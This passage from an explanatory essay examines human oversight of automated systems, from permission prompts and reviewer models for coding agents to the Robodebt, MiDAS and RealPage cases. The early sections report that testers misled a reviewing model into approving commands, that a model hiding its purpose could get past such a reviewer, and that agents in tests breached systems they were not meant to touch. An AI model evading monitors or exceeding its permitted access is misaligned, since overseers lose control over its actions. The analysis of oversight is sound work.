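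The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7%, users had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats rising interruptions among customers as a sign of active monitoring and falling interventions among staff as a sign of a better agent. Both readings are plausible, so the number of interruptions alone doesn't show how closely people are watching.

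Mitchell and colleagues make the opposing case, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user wants the agent to finish her task but is also supposed to hold it back. She has to follow its plan, reasoning, choice of tools and tool inputs, all of which arrive faster than she can read. Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes the tests. Meanwhile, like Bainbridge's plant operators, they lose practice in the work they are checking.

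Developers can also weaken human supervision without meaning to. They often train or evaluate agents on users' reactions, including approvals. When a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, the approval counts as a success. The next version of the agent may then produce more summaries that are easy to skim and fewer that prompt a second look.

Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research and report no experiment of their own. Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from developers' self-reports, and the long-term loss of skill among people who supervise agents is still a prediction. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise while its plan is under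 way. This is a fair point about how hard the job is, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

The best evidence on fatigue comes from Anthropic's August announcement. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

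The testers were in the loop by any definition, and they missed 86% of the planted errors. The decline in their catch rate within a session supports Mitchell and colleagues on approval fatigue, as well as Anthropic's claim that compulsory approval achieves little. Testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own code, so the real catch rate may be higher, but low stakes alone would not easily explain the drop over a session.

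Whether a user's attention is better spent interrupting an agent than approving each action depends on how quickly an error causes damage. If an agent misunderstands a request and spends 20 minutes building the wrong feature, the user has plenty of time to interrupt, and she may notice the problem sooner by looking at the work as a whole than by reading 60 approval prompts. If an agent deletes a customer database, she has no time to interrupt. She can prevent the deletion only by refusing the command beforehand, and she loses that chance when she stops approving each action.

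The two sides are closer on remedies than their arguments suggest. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to reserve approval for decisions that need human judgement rather than add more prompts, let users review related actions together, and plant known errors to see whether users catch them. They also want employers to add breaks, rotate staff, and avoid assigning approval to people who benefit from approving quickly. They admit that measuring how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data.

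Anthropic's figures suggest that people engage more with larger decisions. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, so they are evidently reading at least some of the plans. Neither rate measures how many bad proposals get through, and users may reject a plan because they dislike the design.

### When a second model approves

Both companies now also let a second model review the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the reviewing model as "a substitute for a human approver". Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and has since extended it to interactive sessions on every plan.

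In OpenAI's version, Auto-review, an agent reviews actions that would take Codex outside the restricted area in which it normally runs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the area and needed no review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

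The user was therefore in the loop for the three questions she had to answer. With manual approval, she would have had to answer 720. The 713 actions that the reviewing agent approved did not depend on her. For those, she was on the loop if she was watching and could have stopped an action in time, and out of the loop if she was away. The reviewing agent's approval doesn't put a human in the loop, any more than a chatbot's approval of a specialist agent's steps would.

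*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), however, lists AI-assisted oversight as a form of human oversight, along with approval checkpoints and monitoring. This makes sense if a model sorts the agent's actions and a person decides on the worrying ones, but it is misleading if the model decides without informing anyone. In that case, the title Trębacz and colleagues chose is more accurate.

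A second model may nevertheless prevent more harm than a person. Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through its reviewing model, which blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The model blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked six that the model had let through. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Review by a human in the loop therefore let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as review by the model alone.

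This is a company's study of its own product, and it used commands chosen to be plainly dangerous. The reviewer did worse on harder cases. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, it missed 17% of them. Anthropic called this "arguably a regression" for anyone who had been approving every action carefully. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested a later version with artificial cases designed to get past it, and the reviewer missed 7% even after improvements.

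Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the reviewing model. But users choose their mode and may use manual approval for riskier work, so the gap can't all be attributed to the reviewing model.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined among the 52 real cases, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite their history. The reviewer has to infer what the user meant, which is a good reason to ask her about the few actions where her intention is in doubt. The reviewer has an advantage over her on long runs of routine commands, since its block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

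Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it wouldn't protect against a model that hid its purpose. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do the harm inside the restricted area, which the reviewer doesn't check.

Automatic review can also change how often the agent asks the user questions. In February, Anthropic described Claude's clarifying questions as an important kind of oversight and reported that Claude asked them more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for such questions. Switching to auto mode therefore removes not only the prompts but also some of the questions that would have kept the user in the loop.

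Claude Code puts the user back in the loop by returning to manual approval if the reviewing model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the user may have been doing something else for an hour, and she has to judge a command from a task she stopped following. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who had to take over from automated industrial controls.

### Permission and reach

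Anthropic and OpenAI both separate an agent's approval settings from its *sandbox*. Approval settings determine when the agent has to ask for permission, and the sandbox limits which files and networks its commands can reach. An agent set to "never ask" but confined to one folder with no network connection could do less damage than a closely supervised agent with the password to a company's live database.

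The barriers can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test the month before. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The agents were not meant to touch any of these systems, so an agent may be able to reach more than its assigned position permits.

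## How well the position predicts harm

People who rank systems by position usually reason that a human who must approve an action, or can stop it, keeps some of the system's errors from taking effect, and that a system acts faster and on more cases when it doesn't have to wait for a human. If both are true, a system can do more harm the less a human is involved.

This argument is sound for a single system. If the benefits office keeps the same software, claimants and number of proposed stops but removes its caseworkers, it will wrongly stop at least as many payments as before. But people also use the positions to compare different systems, such as a spam filter and a program that advises on parole. That works only if no other difference between the systems matters much more than the human's position.

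### Testing the premises

In the experiments on automation bias and permission prompts, reviewers always caught some errors, though sometimes very few. So the premise that humans prevent some errors holds, but it can't be used to predict how many.

The measure also assumes that the human would recognise an error. A caseworker usually checks whether an output follows the office's rule, not whether the rule is right. If the rule treats a couple's shared bank account as fraud, a careful caseworker will confirm that they share an account and approve stopping the payments.

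The premise about speed and volume is true when human time limits the system. It fails when approval takes almost no time, as with Cigna's bulk denials. It also fails when something else limits the system, as with the factory robots that Chan and colleagues describe, which can affect only the products in front of them.

### Harm at every position

If position predicted harm well across systems, some combinations would be hard to find. Examples of all of them exist.

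| Position | Little harm | Great harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A spelling suggestion that the writer can accept or ignore | Cigna's bulk denials and the Lavender target lists, if the published accounts are accurate |
| On the loop | Autocorrect, which changes a word unless the writer changes it back | Knight Capital's trading router |
| Out of the loop | A spam filter; a factory robot that works behind a fence | Robodebt in Australia; MiDAS in Michigan |

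These examples show that a system can do great or little harm from any position. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how often each combination occurs. Even the low-harm systems can do some harm, since a spam filter can discard a job offer and a robot can injure a worker who steps inside its fence.

Robodebt and MiDAS are the best evidence that systems cause more harm when they act more directly, because officials removed humans from the process and then investigated the results. Both systems lacked most of what Chan and colleagues mean by agency, since officials had specified the steps in advance and neither system planned anything. Chan and colleagues accept that automated decisions like these can cause the same diffuse and long-term harms that they expect from more agentic systems.

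### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated it and reported in July 2023. The commission's overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), compares the scheme with the process it replaced.

For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Each year it picked out the 20,000 or so files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide more exact pay records. The department could raise a debt only after these steps.

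Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, mostly without staff. The software sent each person a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was above the limit for full benefits. The department often added a 10% penalty.

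Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her employer reports A$13,000. Averaged over 26 fortnights, this is A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed that amount each fortnight while she was out of work. She declared everything correctly, and she owes nothing because Australian law bases entitlement on what a person actually earns each fortnight.

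The department relied solely on the person accused to catch errors before it raised a debt. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses, and the department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme went back about five years. Some people confirmed their employer's annual figure online because it was correct, with no warning that the software would average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

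In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly 52 times the old rate of review. The press reported many complaints within months, but the scheme continued until November 2019.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". This supports the premise about volume more clearly than the premise about catching errors. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data when people didn't reply. Staff following that rule would have charged the student too. Officers in the older process protected people by looking for evidence of what each person had earned, a step the new rule made unnecessary.

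Humans also had chances to stop the scheme as a whole. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. Members of the appeals tribunal later cancelled individual debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It changed course only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence.

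The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims received about A$112 million from an earlier settlement, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in June 2026. Refunds do not undo years of distress, and the commission's overview mentions press reports of a young man's suicide.

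The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The first was for a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine. The second was for a body able to audit such systems. Neither requires a human to approve each decision.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the software handled suspected fraud by flagging a claim, sending a questionnaire, deciding the case with logic trees (branching sets of fixed rules), issuing a notice and then beginning to collect money. A human could do any of these steps except generate the questionnaire.

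The questionnaire asked claimants questions such as whether they had intentionally given false information, but didn't explain why the agency suspected them. The District Court found that some people never received one and that others had theirs sent to dormant online accounts, because MiDAS went back six years. Under the logic trees, failing to reply counted as fraud. So did certain multiple-choice answers, according to the appeal ruling published by FindLaw. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also suggest that, because of a fault in importing data, the software often accused people without all the information it needed.

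The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. The 93% error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite comes from an early review that had covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The finished review (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017) gives a lower error rate for the software and a separate rate for cases that an investigator had handled.

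| Who decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| An investigator, after the software referred the case | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

These were different groups of cases, and the agency did not explain why some cases were referred. If the software mostly decided cases with no reply and referred those with some response, the group it decided itself would contain far more people who had never seen the questionnaire. The agency's counts also changed, from about 28,000 cases with some staff involvement in May 2017 to 22,589 that had gone to an investigator in August.

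The review also covered only people whom the agency had penalised. It left out anyone an investigator had cleared, so its figures don't reveal the pass-through rate. Suppose investigators received the same mix of cases as the software decided alone, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100, and confirmed all 15 correct ones. For 44% of their findings to be wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 of the 85 wrong ones, a pass-through rate of 14%. But if the software sent them better cases, of which 44% were wrong, and they confirmed every one, the published figures would be the same and the pass-through rate would be 100%.

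Other evidence makes a high rate more likely. The District Court noted that even where software had not decided the whole case, the agency applied the same logic trees, which required a fraud finding when a claimant didn't reply. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged annual pay. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. In another 15%, the agency reversed its finding after contacting the claimant and learning something new, which an investigator might have done before accusing them.

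A reversal doesn't always mean the claimant was owed the money. In most cases the person had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The software may therefore have been better at finding overpayments than fraud, though the agency used it to punish people for fraud.

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General announced final approval of a further $20 million settlement in January 2024 (*Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

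### Rents that landlords could refuse

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Property managers could refuse every recommendation, yet the US government alleged that the software harmed renters across whole cities. In the amended complaint of January 2025, published with the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), the government accused RealPage and six large landlords of breaking antitrust law, which protects competition.

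According to the complaint, landlords agreed to send RealPage confidential data every night, including rents in signed leases and future vacancies. The software combined the data from competing landlords and recommended a price for each floor plan. The next morning a property manager could accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent, or set another rent, so she was in the loop by the do-nothing test.

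The manager could accept many rent recommendations at once but had to refuse them one by one, giving a "specific business commentary" for each refusal. Her refusals went to a pricing adviser at RealPage, who could take a disagreement to her regional manager. RealPage also encouraged landlords to switch on automatic acceptance, which by default covered changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. When it was on, the manager was at most on the loop for changes within those limits.

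According to the complaint, the average acceptance rate for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023 was 40–50%, where a recommendation counts as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%.

The 85% figure is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it looks. If most recommended changes were small, a manager who refused all of them and kept yesterday's rent would usually still be within 5% of the recommendation. But yesterday's rent may itself have come from earlier recommendations, so the 40–50% figure may understate the software's effect. According to the complaint, even when a manager overrode the recommended price for a floor plan, the software could still use competitors' data to adjust the prices of individual flats.

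The alleged harm came from many landlords using the same software. A landlord who raises rents would normally lose tenants to cheaper buildings nearby, but not if those buildings raise their rents too. A RealPage executive, quoted in the complaint, said that if enough landlords used the software they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software. RISMedia reports a White House estimate that algorithmic pricing tools cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023.

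RealPage denies breaking the law. According to Bisnow, the company and its allies say that the software simply follows market trends, and they point to Austin, Texas, where rents have fallen. That doesn't settle the matter, because the government claims that rents were higher than they would have been with real competition, which could be true even if rents fell. The company's lawyer has also complained of "a great deal of misinformation" about the software, according to Ars Technica's *Landlords’ go-to tool to set rent prices to be gutted*.

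In November 2025 the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement that would stop competing landlords from exchanging sensitive data through RealPage and put a court-appointed monitor in place for three years. Under the proposal, users would set their own limits for automatic acceptance and RealPage could not require landlords to accept its prices, according to Reed Smith's *Algorithmic pricing under pressure*. Fisher (2026), commenting on the proposal in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage*, calls the company, as the complaint portrays it, an "algorithmic cartel manager". Separately, eleven landlords agreed to pay $218 million to settle related claims, after earlier deals worth more than $140 million, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*. These settlements don't establish that the allegations are true.

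If the claims are true, better human review wouldn't have helped much. The manager's job was to get a good price for her building, so a high rent that tenants would pay was a success for her. She also couldn't have spotted the harm in a single recommendation, because adding $30 to one flat's rent is an ordinary business decision. Most of the proposed remedy therefore concerns the data and the design of the software.

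### Why human review can look harmful

Comparing the harm done by systems with and without human review can be badly misleading, because organisations tend to assign reviewers where mistakes do the most damage.

Suppose an office sends a million reminder letters a year automatically. One in a hundred is wrong, and each wrong letter costs somebody about £2 in wasted time, so the harm is £20,000. The same office proposes to stop 10,000 people's benefits, 500 of them wrongly, and caseworkers catch half of those errors. The other 250 cost claimants £2,000 each, or £500,000. The process with human review does 25 times as much harm as the automatic one. But without the caseworkers, the harm from stopping benefits would double to £1 million.

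When the sickest patients get the strongest drug, the drug can look deadly. A similar *selection effect* probably explains part of why manual approval looked worse than the reviewing model in Anthropic's comparison. If MiDAS sent its stronger cases to investigators, selection instead made the investigators look better than they were.

An organisation can avoid the problem by choosing at random which cases a human reviews. If that would be unfair to claimants, it can compare cases just above and just below the risk score that triggers a review, like the loan applicants near a bank's cutoff. Comparing results before and after a change is less reliable if the number of cases changes too, as it did with Robodebt.

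Public scandals are also a skewed sample. MiDAS's error rates are known because the state reopened tens of thousands of cases. Nobody has published a similar review of Cigna's denials, so a list of systems with proven high error rates could make decisions by software alone look worse than decisions involving people.

### Choosing the position from the harm

Two governments have used harm to decide how much human involvement a system needs, which reverses the usual inference from position to harm.

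Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a voluntary guide whose second edition appeared in 2020, contains a matrix that plots the severity of harm against its probability. An organisation places a decision in the matrix before choosing whether a human should be in the loop, out of it, or "over the loop", the framework's term for supervising. It should also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, and whether involving a human is feasible. In one example, an online shop that recommends food products can leave humans out of the loop because a poor recommendation does little harm. For safety-critical systems, the framework recommends that a person be able to take control, or that the system shut down safely if nobody can.

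Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and took effect in 2019. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score determines one of four impact levels. The effects of decisions are reversible and brief at Level I, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV. The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Requirements for outside review and for explaining decisions also become stricter at higher levels.

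The score depends partly on precautions. Level III begins above 50% of the maximum, and a department with enough safeguards gets a 15% reduction. A system that scored 58% would drop into Level II, which doesn't require a human to make the decision. The reduction gives departments a reason to improve their data and consult people, but it also means paperwork about safeguards can replace a human decision-maker.

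Starting from harm is more sensible than ranking systems by position, because it gives the shop and the benefits office different answers for a reason both can explain. But it has two weaknesses. Somebody has to estimate the harm beforehand, usually the organisation that wants the system. Robodebt's planners had pilot results showing that most people wouldn't respond, and they went ahead anyway. Requiring a human to decide also doesn't determine what she will check. Michigan's investigators could have satisfied such a rule while applying the same logic trees as the software.

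An organisation should also estimate the harm as if no human were involved. Otherwise it may conclude that the probability of harm is low because a caseworker checks every stop, and then use that estimate to justify removing the caseworker.

### Estimating the harm

A rough estimate of the harm a system does in a year multiplies five factors:

harm = cases × error rate × pass-through rate × severity × share not reversed

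*Cases* are the outputs the system produces. The *error rate* is the share of cases that are wrong, and the *pass-through rate* is the share of those errors that take effect despite the human. *Severity* is the harm one error does if nobody corrects it, and the last factor is the share of errors that nobody corrects afterwards. Counting corrected errors as harmless understates the harm, since a family may have missed its rent before the correction.

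The table compares a company's spam filter with the benefits office's software. All the numbers are invented.

| Factor | Spam filter, out of the loop | Benefits software, in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 10,000,000 blocked messages | 10,000 proposed stops |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 5% |
| Pass-through rate | 100% | 80% |
| Severity | £5 | £3,000 |
| Share not reversed | 50% | 60% |
| Estimated harm | £25,000 | £720,000 |

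The software that needs a human's approval does almost 29 times as much harm as the filter that nobody checks. Removing the caseworkers would raise its harm to £900,000. Training them to let through only 20% of the errors would lower it to £180,000, still seven times the filter's total. The human's position mainly affects the pass-through rate, which can't exceed 100%, while severity differs between the two systems by a factor of 600.

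Putting someone in the loop for the filter would be a waste for the company. At five seconds a message, checking 10 million blocked messages would take nearly 14,000 hours a year and prevent at most £25,000 of harm.

Position can also change the number of cases a system handles, because human reviewers have limited time. Suppose the old Australian process and Robodebt made errors at the same rate, but the old process let through 20% of wrong debts and Robodebt let through all of them. Losing the check would multiply the number of wrong debts by five, and the increase from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week would multiply it by 52, for a combined factor of 260. The 20% is a guess, but the increase in volume would outweigh the lost check even if officers had caught 95% of the errors. The argument that directness leads to harm is therefore strongest for systems whose output was once limited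 by human working hours.

The error rate can also change if managers rely on reviewers and buy cheaper software. The share of errors that are not reversed depends mostly on the action. An appeal can restore a benefit payment, but it can't bring back a database that an AI agent has deleted without a backup.

The estimate doesn't count correct outputs that reviewers wrongly overturn, so an assessor has to add those separately. It is also unsuited to cases like RealPage, where the alleged harm came from many landlords following the recommendations together and could have occurred even if no single recommendation was an error.

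An average error rate can also miss a rare disaster. Judging from an ordinary year, the stockbroker Knight Capital would have estimated its router's error rate at close to zero until the morning the router failed. For a system like that, the assessor also needs to estimate the harm on the worst day, which depends on how fast errors accumulate and how soon someone can switch the system off.
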